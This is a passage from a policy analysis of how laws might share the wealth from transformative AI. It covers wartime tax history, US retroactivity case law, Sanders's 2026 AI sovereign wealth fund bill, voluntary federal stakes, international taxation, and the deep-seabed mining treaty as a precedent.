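Scheve and Stasavage support their claim by comparing countries over time. In rich countries that mobilised for the First World War, the average top rate of income tax rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920. In those that didn't, it rose from 10% to 17%. These figures come from their later book, *Taxing the Rich* (2016), which the law professor Hemel reviews in *Taxation as Compensation*. The book finds no significant rise in top rates in the ten years after a country gave all men the vote, and little sign that governments respond to growing inequality by taxing the rich more. Scheve and Stasavage had already found much the same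 in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, which tested war and democracy as explanations for inheritance taxes between 1816 and 2000.

This is a reason to doubt that voters will pass a sharing law simply because AI has made the country very unequal. How strong a reason it is depends on why the wars had this effect.

Scheve and Stasavage think fairness was the reason. People said that if the state conscripted poor men's bodies, it should conscript rich men's wealth. In the arguments about fair taxation that they collected from the British Parliament, speakers said the rich should make up for some other unequal treatment in fewer than 6% of cases before the war and 62% during it.

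Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, looks for the same effect within one country, where every constituency shared the same national debt. He matched the home addresses of 839,626 British war dead to 509 constituencies in England and Wales. For each extra percentage point in the death rate among local conscripts, left-wing parties gained about half a percentage point of the vote between 1918 and 1935. MPs from constituencies with more deaths were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives, who had traditionally opposed them. This is good evidence that sacrifice changed what voters wanted, though Tchaouchev doesn't rule out that governments also taxed the rich because they needed the money. Grievances also don't always lead to redistribution. Research he cites links local war deaths in Germany to support for the extreme right.

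Hemel offers a rival explanation based on bargaining power. Armies of that period needed millions of men, most of whom weren't rich. The state couldn't do without them, so they could demand a lot in return, and taxes on the rich were part of what they got. Hemel admits that neither account easily explains why rates stayed so high afterwards. The top American rate was above 90% for more than a decade after the Korean War.

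The two explanations lead to different forecasts for AI. If fairness was decisive, people who lost their livelihoods to AI could make a similar claim for compensation, particularly against companies that trained their models on the public's writing and built on publicly funded research. If bargaining power was decisive, a law left until after transformative AI would be much less likely to pass, because automation would have taken that power away.

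In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) studied up to 18 countries and found that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. This condition matters under either explanation. The wars destroyed much private wealth, whereas an AI boom would create it, so AI's owners would be at their richest just when the public asked them to pay.

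### How far back an American tax can reach

A late law that taxes only future profits isn't retroactive. Congress would raise the question of retroactivity if it taxed gains that owners made before the law existed, as the European levies did.

The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Carlton* (1994). In October 1986, Congress created an estate tax deduction to encourage owners to sell their companies to the employees, but forgot to require that the deceased had owned the shares. Jerry Carlton, the executor of an estate, bought $11.2 million of shares in a telephone company and sold them to its employee plan two days later for $10.6 million. The estate lost $631,000 on the trade but saved $2.5 million in tax. Congress had expected the deduction to cost $300 million over five years, then discovered it might cost $7 billion. In December 1987, it closed the loophole, effective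 from the day the deduction began.

Carlton lost even though he had followed the law as it stood. "Tax legislation is not a promise," Justice Blackmun wrote for the majority. The court held that a retroactive tax is constitutional if it serves a legitimate purpose by rational means. It also noted that Congress had acted promptly and reached back only a little more than a year.

It isn't clear how much further Congress could go. Justice O'Connor agreed with the result but thought reaching back beyond the year before the legislative session would raise serious constitutional questions. In decisions from the 1920s, the Supreme Court struck down the retroactive part of the first federal gift tax, but later courts have treated those decisions as applying mainly to a "wholly new tax". A federal appeals court also upheld a 2017 tax on foreign profits that American shareholders' companies had built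 up over 30 years. The Supreme Court heard that case, *Moore v. United States*, but didn't rule on retroactivity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Retroactive Federal Tax Legislation and Due Process* (2026).

For a tax passed in 2037, the risk would depend on its design:

| What Congress does in 2037 | Likely position under these cases |
|---|---|
| Raises the existing profit tax from January 2037 | Routine |
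| Raises the existing profit tax on 2036 profits | Probably allowed, as in *Carlton* |
| Creates a new AI tax on profits from 2033 | Doubtful, because the tax is new and reaches back four years |
| Taxes gains since 2030 that owners haven't yet paid tax on | Supported by the appeals court in *Moore*, but the Supreme Court hasn't decided |

The last option might also conflict with a separate rule that Congress must divide some direct taxes among the states by population. Reaching back four years, as West Germany did, would exceed the retroactive periods that the Supreme Court approved in the cases O'Connor listed.

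These cases give Congress a reason to pass a small AI tax early, even if it wants to wait before collecting much. If the tax already exists at 1% and a later Congress raises it to 20%, backdating the increase by a year, the gift-tax decisions would be weak grounds for a challenge because Congress would be amending an existing tax. If no such tax exists, owners can argue that nobody could have foreseen a backdated one.

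### How well these cases fit AI

The cases suggest that a government can often set the tax rate late if it already owns the resource or has a capable tax authority that owners can't escape. They give less support for delaying decisions about ownership, which Norway settled before anyone had found oil, or rules for saving, which Alaska adopted only after it had spent $900 million. Different parts of a sharing law may therefore have different deadlines.

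Governments can no longer claim ownership of the leading AI companies cheaply. Norway's act of 1963 took nothing from anyone, whereas even a small stake in Anthropic is now worth billions of dollars. A government could still claim things that aren't yet valuable, as countries did by treaty with minerals on the deep seabed. The scarce orbits, radio spectrum and sites that Korinek and Lockwood would tax could be candidates.

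Oil fields also can't be moved, so oil companies in Norway had to accept the special tax or give up the Ekofisk field. An AI company can copy its model abroad, and would have to stay only if chips or electricity were scarce elsewhere.

Norway also had plenty of time, with twelve years between its claim to the shelf and its special tax, and another fifteen before it created the fund. Throughout, oil was one part of a larger economy and didn't make the state less dependent on its people. None of the governments in these cases could run a country with machines instead. Labour could tax the utilities in 1997 because voters, who also did the country's work, had just elected it. Even the American occupiers of Japan needed Japanese officials to collect the levy.

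The cases are also few, and they mostly come from governments that passed a law. Suppose ten countries consider a levy, owners block it in eight, and the other two collect what they planned. A historian who studies only the levies that passed will find that they always work, even though only two of the ten countries collected anything. Britain debated a capital levy between the wars but never introduced one. Hungary passed one in the 1920s, but large landowners and small farmers united against it, and the government soon repealed it.

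## Whether early laws can be passed: the American proposals of 2026

In 2026, American politicians and AI companies proposed several sharing laws before the large gains from AI had arrived, so the proposals are a good test of whether a legislature will act early. Congress had passed none of them by early December.

The most ambitious proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. It would give the public half of every large AI company. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that the public should share in the wealth, as Norwegians share in their oil, because AI companies trained their models on humanity's books, art, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment.

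### Which companies would pay

The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robots, or AI models trained with at least 10^25 operations. It would cover chip makers and cloud companies as well as developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the fund wouldn't depend on the success of just one part of the industry.

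Many of these companies also have other businesses. The bill would give them 90 days to separate their AI business completely, with no shared directors, investments or joint ventures, and missing the deadline wouldn't postpone the tax. The break-up of the Bell System took about two years after the company agreed to it. A company like Google, which uses AI throughout its search engine, might struggle even to decide which parts count as its AI business.

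### Why the tax is paid in new shares

A company with 100 million shares would issue 100 million more and give them to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. Existing owners would keep all their shares, but if the company was worth $200 billion, each share would fall in value from $2,000 to $1,000. The company would have to issue matching shares in every class, including any with extra votes. Anthropic's founders would go from holding 50.1% of the general vote to about 25%.

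The idea comes from *Sharing the Algorithm*, by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz. They point out that even a company that is losing money can pay in shares, and that shares give the public a say in how the company behaves. As a recent precedent for compensation in shares, they cite Clearview AI, a face-recognition company that settled a privacy lawsuit by giving the people affected a 23% stake. But they do not envisage a controlling stake, and they expect the tax to discourage some investment.

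Sanders describes the 50% tax as one-time, but his bill also taxes later share issues. Whenever a company issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to issue the same number to the fund. This would prevent the dilution that shrinks an ordinary public stake, but it would make raising money much more expensive. If a company sold $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre, private investors would put up all the money and the fund would get half of the data centre's value. Private shareholders as a group would gain only if the data centre were worth more than $20 billion.

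If the company borrowed the $10 billion instead, the fund would in effect bear half the cost of repaying it, and the project would be worthwhile at any value above $10 billion plus interest. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to borrow rather than sell shares, and a company with heavy debts is more likely to fail if the AI boom ends.

### Who would cast the public's votes

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose the members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They couldn't own AI shares, or work for a covered company for five years after leaving.

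The commission would use its shares to elect as many directors as it could to each company's board. Those directors would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. They could put these goals ahead of profit, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it.

With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority but would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one. It would have nearly full control of a company with thousands of small shareholders, many of whom never vote, but could deadlock with a founder who held most of the other half.

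### Whether the fund could pay $1,000 a year

Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would start with $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since a 5% payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of 342 million people. But the $7 trillion is half of what investors thought the companies were worth without the law.

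| | Size of fund | 5% payout | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 |
| If the law cut the companies' value by a third | $4.7 trillion | $233 billion | $680 |
| Fund needed to pay $12,000 a year | $82 trillion | $4.1 trillion | $12,000 |

For the fund to replace even a low wage, as in the last row, the companies would need to be worth about $164 trillion, nearly twelve times their value in Sanders's estimate. That is hard to imagine in today's economy, though less so in one that AI has transformed.

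The fund would also need cash. Sanders expects it to come from dividends, but he acknowledges that many AI companies make no profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Because private shareholders would own the other half, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion.

Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, warns that without dividends the government would have to sell shares and might eventually have none left. Roll Call reports that the fund couldn't sell its shares, but the bill itself only bars payouts that would require a sale. If the commission did sell 5% of its shares every year, a 50% stake, along with its voting power, would shrink to about 30% in ten years. But if share prices rose by 5% a year, the remaining shares would be worth nearly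 as much as the original stake.

Even if there were enough cash, nobody would be entitled to $1,000. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund each year, but Congress would have to vote for the spending and could spend the money on health care, education or housing. As in Alaska, the payments could shrink even if the fund survived.

### A tax or a taking

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay just compensation when it takes private property, but not when it collects a valid tax. If courts treated the share transfer as a taking rather than a tax, the government would owe the shareholders roughly what the shares were worth. The public would have bought half the industry at the market price instead of receiving it.

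*Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy published before Sanders released the bill, argues that the plan is a taking whatever he calls it. If the name decided the matter, it says, Congress could take over somebody's house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land-use rights. The post adds that control over how property is used is a central part of owning it, and that Sanders openly wants control.

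Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that issuing new shares dilutes the old ones without confiscating them. They also cite a 1929 Supreme Court case that upheld a Maryland tax paid in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. They admit that the largest obstacle is fungibility, meaning whether one unit of the property is as good as another. Courts have tended to treat a general demand for money as a tax, and a demand for a specific, irreplaceable asset as a taking. Investors treat listed shares almost like cash, but no court has decided whether that is enough to make a demand for shares a tax.

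The bill makes this argument harder to win because a company couldn't pay in cash, or even in its own shares bought back on the market. A government that only wanted revenue would have no reason to refuse either. Half the votes in a particular company are also much less like an ordinary commodity than oyster shells are. Congress could improve its chances by accepting cash or non-voting shares, but companies could then avoid giving the public the control that Sanders wants.

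Other features of the bill make it look more like a tax. It covers every company above a stated size and sends the proceeds to the general public. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill's constitutionality, but it doesn't predict who would win.

### A direct tax or an excise

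Even if that argument succeeded, the Constitution would still require Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. Suppose two states have equal populations, but AI companies are worth $1 trillion in one and $20 billion in the other. Congress would have to raise the same amount from each state, so it couldn't apply a uniform 50% rate. To raise $10 billion from each, it would have to tax the companies at 1% in the first state and 50% in the second.

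Income taxes are exempt from this rule, as are excises, which are taxes on activities or transactions. Sanders calls his tax an excise on "systemically important AI activity". In 1911, the Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning when it upheld a federal tax on corporations' income as an excise on doing business as a corporation. But that tax took 1% of a company's income, while Sanders's would take half of the company. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think their tax could count as an excise, but concede that its economic effect looks more like that of a property tax.

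Scholars disagree about how much the rule covers. Schizer and Calabresi (2025), in *Wealth Taxes Under the Constitution*, think direct taxes include more than taxes on people and land, but treat taxes on transactions as indirect. On their view, the tax on later share issues would probably be safer than the initial 50%, because issuing shares to an investor is a transaction and owning a company isn't. Glogower (2024) would apply the rule to fewer taxes, but would also limit Congress based on who pays a tax and how heavy it is. A 50% tax on a small group of companies might fail that test even if the rule didn't cover it.

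Brooks and Gamage suggest that Congress could prepare for defeat in court by writing a fallback into a wealth tax, which would make it an apportioned tax if the court required apportionment. A separate programme would then send excess revenue back to poorer states. Sanders's bill has no such fallback.

This uncertainty is a reason to pass a law early. If the Supreme Court struck down a 2027 tax in 2030, and the large gains came in 2035, Congress would have five years to write a better one. If Congress first legislated in 2037, a court case that also lasted three years could leave people without support after their wages had disappeared.

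### Stakes that companies agree to

A company that gives shares voluntarily can hardly call the transfer a taking. President Trump said in June that he would meet AI companies to discuss federal stakes, and that "pieces could be given to the American public", Roll Call reports. According to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured putting the shares in Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund.

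Gardels also favours personal accounts, but accounts for children would do little for a 50-year-old who had just lost a job to AI. Amodei has suggested "universal capital accounts", which would presumably cover adults too.

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April. The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, including those who own no shares, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Donated shares would provide the initial capital, so taxpayers wouldn't have to buy any. The administration would probably still need Congress's permission to hold the shares, according to Fortune (2026).

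The amounts under discussion were much smaller than in Sanders's bill. Altman was in talks with Trump about giving the government 5% of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report cited in the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm*. At Fortune's $850 billion valuation, that stake would be worth about $43 billion, or $125 per American. Paying out 5% of its value each year would give each person $6. Even if every company that Sanders wants to tax gave a 5% stake, the annual payout would be about $100 per person.

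In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz regard voluntary stakes as a form of corruption, with companies giving the president shares to stall regulation. They expect the public to receive non-voting shares on terms that are negotiated in private and that this administration or the next could cancel. A law that set the terms in public would answer part of this objection and be harder to cancel.

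The government already owns parts of many companies. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, counts 30 deals since January 2025, worth $27 billion. They include an $8.9 billion investment in the chip maker Intel. Any income from these holdings goes to the government with no specific purpose, and Schena knows of no rule that would direct it to people harmed by AI. For a federal stake to work as a sharing law, Congress must therefore also decide who gets the money. Trump called for a national sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but his administration has made little progress on one.

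In 2025, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed an AI Horizon Fund that would rely on contributions from AI companies rather than ownership of them. The money would help pay for things such as retraining workers and building the infrastructure that AI needs. Like the GI Bill, the fund would suit partial automation better than an economy in which machines did nearly all the work.

### Political control and conflicts of interest

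The Volokh Conspiracy asks whether Sanders's supporters would want somebody like Trump to control the AI industry. The limits on commissioners' party membership and removal are meant to prevent this, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare the commission with the Federal Reserve. But if one party held the White House and both houses of Congress, it would write every list of candidates and choose from them. Since 2020, the Supreme Court has also narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal, so the commissioners might be less independent than intended.

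People who fear concentrated power could reasonably oppose the bill, because a president who controlled the commission would have a veto inside every leading AI company. Non-voting shares could give the public the same income without giving any president that power. Sanders would answer that the income isn't enough, because a handful of owners would still decide how to develop AI. The think tank American Action Forum objects that government directors could slow innovation, but Sanders considers the power to slow AI down an advantage.

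A government that owns shares may also regulate less strictly. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* cites Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, who points out that the government also buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. The danger is more than theoretical, since officials discussed taking stakes in AI companies shortly before the government forced Anthropic to restrict access to one of its models.

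The corporate tax already creates some of this conflict, because the government gets up to $21 of every $100 of profit. Under Sanders's bill, it would get that $21 and own half of the remaining $79, for a total of $60.50. If a regulator delayed a model that would have earned $10 billion, the public would lose about $6 billion instead of $2.1 billion. The commission wouldn't be the regulator, and public safety would be one of its duties. But Congress, which oversees the regulators, would be spending the fund's money.

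Avi-Yonah would separate control from income. He wants the government to hold a "golden share", a single special share that carries a veto over major decisions, like the one it received when a Japanese company bought U.S. Steel. A golden share would give the government little financial reason to treat a company leniently. It also wouldn't raise any money, so a separate tax would be needed to share the wealth.

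### Risk to public money

A government stake in a company that loses billions of dollars a year could turn into a bailout, as Fortune (2026) warned when Trump's talks became public. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, made an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. This is a good objection to buying shares with taxpayers' money, but a much weaker one to Sanders's bill, because the government would pay nothing for its shares and couldn't use the fund to rescue a failing company.

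The public could still lose indirectly. Eight large technology companies make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, according to the Congressional Research Service, so an AI crash would damage pensions and tax revenue even without the fund. The fund's payments would fall at the same time, and if people had come to rely on them, Congress might repeal the ban on bailouts.

Existing shareholders, including ordinary people with retirement savings, would also lose shares worth $7 trillion on the day the tax took effect. If AI shares are distributed like other American shares, of which the richest tenth own 93%, everyone else would together lose about $490 billion. That is $1,600 each on average, in return for a claim on the fund worth about $20,000. Most people would be much better off even if the law substantially reduced the companies' value, provided that Congress paid them.

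### What voters told pollsters

Polling suggests that the idea is popular. In June 2026, just after Sanders introduced the bill, the polling company Verasight asked American adults about a proposal to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 69% were in favour, with support from 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans. Verasight recruited the 1,690 respondents by post, by text message and online, and weighted their answers to match the population.

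Verasight randomly assigned some respondents to a version that named Sanders. Support in that group was 64% overall and 48% among Republicans. If the two groups were about equal in size, each group's overall figure has a margin of error of roughly four points, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The drop among Republicans is larger, but it is based on only a few hundred people.

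The wording may matter more than the name. "A fund owned by the American public" sounds better than government ownership, and Verasight's description of the proposal mentions no drawbacks. Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025) reported that fewer than a quarter of voters approved when asked a more general question about the government taking a large part of a private company. Both results could be accurate, because many people seem to like receiving a share of AI's profits but dislike politicians running companies, and Sanders's bill would do both.

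### What the industry can spend

Opponents of the bill would have plenty of money to emphasise the part voters dislike. Leading the Future, a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. But the industry isn't united, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

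These groups were fighting mainly over regulation, so their budgets don't show what the owners would spend to keep half their shares. California's billionaires spent about 0.4% of what the tax on them was expected to raise. The same percentage of $7 trillion would be $28 billion. According to Roll Call, Sanders told reporters that the companies were already harder to negotiate with because they could spend against their opponents.

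### Where the proposals stood

| Proposal | What the public would get | Who has to agree | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half of every large AI company | House, Senate and president | In a Senate committee in August |
| Federal stakes by agreement | 5% in the reported OpenAI talks | The company, the president and probably Congress | No details released by July |
| AI shares in Trump Accounts | Not settled | The companies and the administration, possibly Congress | Discussed by officials, no decision |
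| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | A stake for every citizen, size not fixed | The companies and probably Congress | A company proposal |
| Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Spending on workers and infrastructure | Congress | A senator's policy plan |

By the autumn, only Anthropic had moved far towards giving up shares. It had announced its Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic itself would own.

Sanders's bill was likely to fail in a Republican-controlled Congress. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed it in committee two months after he introduced it, and it will lapse when the Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. A later Congress might pass the tax through budget reconciliation, but that procedure is for provisions that mainly affect the budget. Opponents could therefore probably remove the forced break-ups, and perhaps the board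 seats, unless 60 senators voted to keep them.

Congress may still be able to act early, even though the bill has failed so far. Most bills fail, and this one combined a very high tax with government directors and the break-up of some of America's largest companies. A 5% non-voting stake would be much easier to pass, and Congress hasn't yet voted on one. Sanders, Trump and OpenAI all accept that the public should own part of the industry. They disagree about how much it should own, whether companies should have a choice, and whether the shares should carry votes.

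Those disagreements may be harder to settle as the companies grow. Half of Anthropic was worth about $480 billion when Sanders introduced his bill. By the end of November, after a public offering that brought in new shareholders, it was worth $750 billion. If Sanders reintroduces the bill in 2027, he will be asking Congress to take more wealth from more voters, and few of them will have lost a job to AI by then.

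## Gains that are owned or made in another country

Congress can vote on whether Americans should own half of Anthropic, but the parliaments of Kenya and Portugal can't, because the company and its founders are outside their jurisdiction. A country without leading AI companies can't secure a share of the wealth by passing a law late, however badly its people need the money by then.

In their model, Growiec and colleagues let foreigners own part of a country's machines and AI and take the income home. Suppose such a country produces 100, of which 10 is wages and 90 is income from machines and AI. If foreigners own 80% of the machines and AI, 72 leaves the country and residents keep 28. Even if the government taxed residents at 100%, it would have only 28 to share among them. A 15% tax on the income that leaves would add almost 11.

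Countries that do have AI companies can pass a late law, but some of the owners and profits may have left by then.

### How easily owners and profits leave

Rich people seem to move less than governments fear. Research that Wossnig summarises found that each percentage point of a wealth tax reduces the number of very wealthy residents by about 2%. In Wossnig's simulation of a 3% yearly wealth tax, households eventually move about 6% of their shares abroad and hide or reclassify about 2% of the rest, so the government can still tax about 92% of the shares. These estimates come from economies without transformative AI, and people with trillions at stake might try harder to avoid the tax.

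A company can move its profits to another country without moving its researchers or data centres. It transfers the rights to its AI model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, and the subsidiary collects licence fees from customers everywhere.

In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed to limit this practice with a global minimum tax of 15% on corporate groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a group pays only 5% on its profits in some country, that country can collect the missing 10 percentage points. If it doesn't, other countries where the group operates can collect them instead.

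In January 2026, the participating countries agreed that if a group with an American parent company pays less than the minimum tax in one country, other participating countries will not collect the difference, on the grounds that the United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits. This exemption covers most of the leading AI companies. The low-tax country can still collect the difference itself, but it has less reason to now that the other participating countries won't.

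The minimum tax also exempts part of the profit from physical operations. Once transitional rates end in 2033, the exempt amount will be 5% of the value of a group's buildings and equipment in a country, plus 5% of its payroll there. If a data centre worth $10 billion earns $800 million in a country with no corporate tax, the first $500 million is exempt, and the 15% tax on the rest is $45 million, less than 6% of the profit. Countries can therefore still compete for data centres by offering low taxes.

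The minimum tax does little for a country that only buys AI, even without exemptions, because it sets a floor under the tax rate but leaves the profits wherever the company reports them. A companion plan would have moved some profit to the countries where customers live. It covered companies with more than €20 billion in revenue and would have reallocated a quarter of any profit above 10% of revenue. If an AI company made $400 billion in profit on $1 trillion in revenue, the plan would have moved $75 billion, and a country with 2% of the sales could have taxed $1.5 billion of that. The plan couldn't take effect without the United States, which never ratified it.

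### Taxing AI where people use it

A government doesn't need a treaty to tax sales to its own residents. Nearly every country except the United States has a value-added tax, a general tax on consumption, and many already collect it on digital services from abroad. Some countries have also introduced digital services taxes on large technology companies' revenue from local users, wherever the companies report their profits.

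These taxes can be passed late in principle, but the companies' home government may object. Canada passed a 3% digital services tax in 2024. In June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, it dropped the tax because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. A general consumption tax is easier to defend because it doesn't single out American companies, but customers pay much of it through higher prices, as they do with a digital services tax if the companies can pass it on.

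A government can also tax licence fees as they leave the country. This worked well in Wossnig's simulation, but many tax treaties prevent it. The treaty between Britain and the United States, for example, generally lets only the recipient's country tax such fees. Britain could renegotiate the treaty or leave it, and would probably meet less resistance if it did so before the fees became a large source of American income.

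To enforce any of these taxes, a government can threaten to shut a company out of its market. That threat weakens once hospitals, banks and the tax office depend on the company's AI.

### Buying 2% now or taxing sales later

Owning shares gives a country a claim on profits from customers all over the world. Norway's oil fund already owns, on average, about 1.5% of the world's listed companies, so a rich country could hold a stake of that size in AI companies.

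A hypothetical country produces 2% of world output, or about $2.4 trillion a year. It could borrow $280 billion at 4% interest to buy 2% of the leading AI companies, which are together worth $14 trillion by Sanders's estimate. Or it could buy nothing and later charge a 10% levy on AI sales to its residents, who account for 2% of the companies' worldwide sales.

In ten years, either AI has succeeded and the companies are worth five times as much, or it has disappointed and they have lost 80% of their value. Their yearly profits are 5% of their value. Worldwide sales are $10 trillion after success and $1 trillion after disappointment.

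| | AI succeeds | AI disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the 2% stake | $1.4 trillion | $56 billion |
| Country's share of yearly profits | $70 billion | $2.8 billion |
| The same after interest on the loan | $59 billion | −$8 billion |
| Yearly revenue from the 10% levy | $20 billion | $2 billion |

If AI succeeds, the shares earn about three times as much as the levy raises. But if AI has a one-in-six chance of succeeding, which would make $14 trillion a fair price before interest, the levy raises an average of $5 billion a year and the shares earn an average of about $3 billion. The levy averages more because the country doesn't have to buy anything first.

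The shares still have the insurance value that Korinek and Lockwood describe, whereas the country is least certain of collecting the levy when AI succeeds. If it had only a 50% chance of collecting the levy after AI succeeded, the levy's average yield would fall to $3.3 billion. If the companies also passed half of the levy on to customers, less than $2 billion of that would come from abroad. A country could buy the shares and still try to collect the levy.

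Foreign shares depend on the laws of the country where the company is based. If Congress passed Sanders's bill, the new shares would cut a foreign country's 2% stake to 1%, so a law that shared wealth among Americans would take some of it from foreigners. The American government could also freeze the shares during a conflict, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central-bank reserves in 2022. And many poor countries couldn't borrow 12% of a year's output at 4% interest to buy the shares.

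### Hosting the data centres

A country can instead try to bring some of the machines within its borders, where it can tax the buildings, electricity and profits from the hardware. If nearly all income came to be earned from hardware, as Growiec and colleagues expect, these taxes would raise a great deal, even if foreigners owned the machines.

Hosting data centres would help much less if the lasting profit went to the owners of AI models, as Wossnig assumes. Even a state that owned its data centre would have to pay licence fees to run a foreign model.

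The hosts also depend on other countries for new chips, which a data centre needs every few years. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, so a host that imposed a tax the US government disliked might be unable to get replacements.

### Asking AI's home countries to share

Countries that can't afford shares or data centres can only share in the gains through an agreement with the countries that have the wealth. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) considers sharing the resources for developing AI, access to AI systems, or money. Money is the most flexible because recipients can spend it on AI or something else.

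Access to AI may spread without an agreement. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, which was 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia, but prices were falling rapidly. Dennis and colleagues accept that market forces might make some benefit sharing redundant. Cheaper software would benefit an Indian programmer who lost work to AI, but it wouldn't replace their lost wages.

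One of their suggestions is for a group of governments to buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to people in other countries. In the successful case above, a 2% stake earning $70 billion a year could pay $100 to each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. A company could also promise to donate its profits, as under the Windfall Clause.

Governments could increase foreign aid as AI made them richer, but their record is poor. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income, and in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that target. Dennis and colleagues argue that poorer countries would probably doubt a promise to give more, because it would be hard to enforce. A donor could also threaten to stop the payments unless the recipient changed its policies, and by then the recipient might have few other sources of income.

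Governments with leading AI companies might still share out of self-interest. Dennis and colleagues suggest that these governments could offer benefits to countries that follow safety standards or help enforce export controls. Such a bargain lasts only while the richer government needs the other's cooperation. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) also stresses that rivalry between the United States and China affects how AI's benefits spread.

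### Sharing the seabed before anyone could mine it

Countries have tried once before to agree on how to share a new source of wealth long before anyone could extract it. In 1873, the HMS Challenger expedition found lumps of metal-rich rock on the deep ocean floor. These nodules contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, and many lie in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Mexico and Hawaii.

In 1970, the UN General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of mankind. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea made this principle treaty law. No country could claim this area, and countries would have to fairly share the financial benefits of mining it, with particular attention to developing countries' needs, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) explains.

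The 1982 terms were demanding. A new International Seabed Authority would issue contracts, and an international company called the Enterprise would mine on behalf of everyone. A private company that applied for a site had to offer an area big enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve half of it for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The text published by the United Nations also required the company to license its technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise couldn't buy something equally good elsewhere. That duty would last until the Enterprise had been producing commercially for ten years.

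The treaty limited production and set out payments in detail. A company could choose, for example, to pay 5% of the market value of its metals for the first ten years and 12% after that. Nobody had yet mined the deep seabed commercially, so these terms took nothing from an existing business.

Rich countries objected anyway. President Reagan refused to sign, citing the rules on seabed mining, including the forced transfer of technology. Britain and West Germany didn't sign either. Congress had already passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980, which let the American government license companies to mine in international waters.

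### What it cost to bring rich countries in

By the early 1990s, the treaty was about to take effect with hardly any industrial countries as members. Governments renegotiated the mining rules. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) cites a growing reliance on market principles and the wish for universal participation as reasons for the change. Its terms prevail where they conflict with those of 1982.

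The agreement kept the common heritage principle but removed compulsory technology transfer and production limits. It replaced the fixed payments with a rule that rates should be similar to those for mining the same minerals on land, according to ChanRobles Virtual Law Library's *Financial Terms of Contracts*. It also cancelled most of the provisions for a later conference to review the system, according to the legal database ECOLEX.

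These concessions persuaded most rich countries to join. Britain, Germany and Japan did so within a few years, and the Authority now has 172 member states. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate never approved the treaty, so poorer countries had given up their strongest terms without gaining the member whose absence mattered most.

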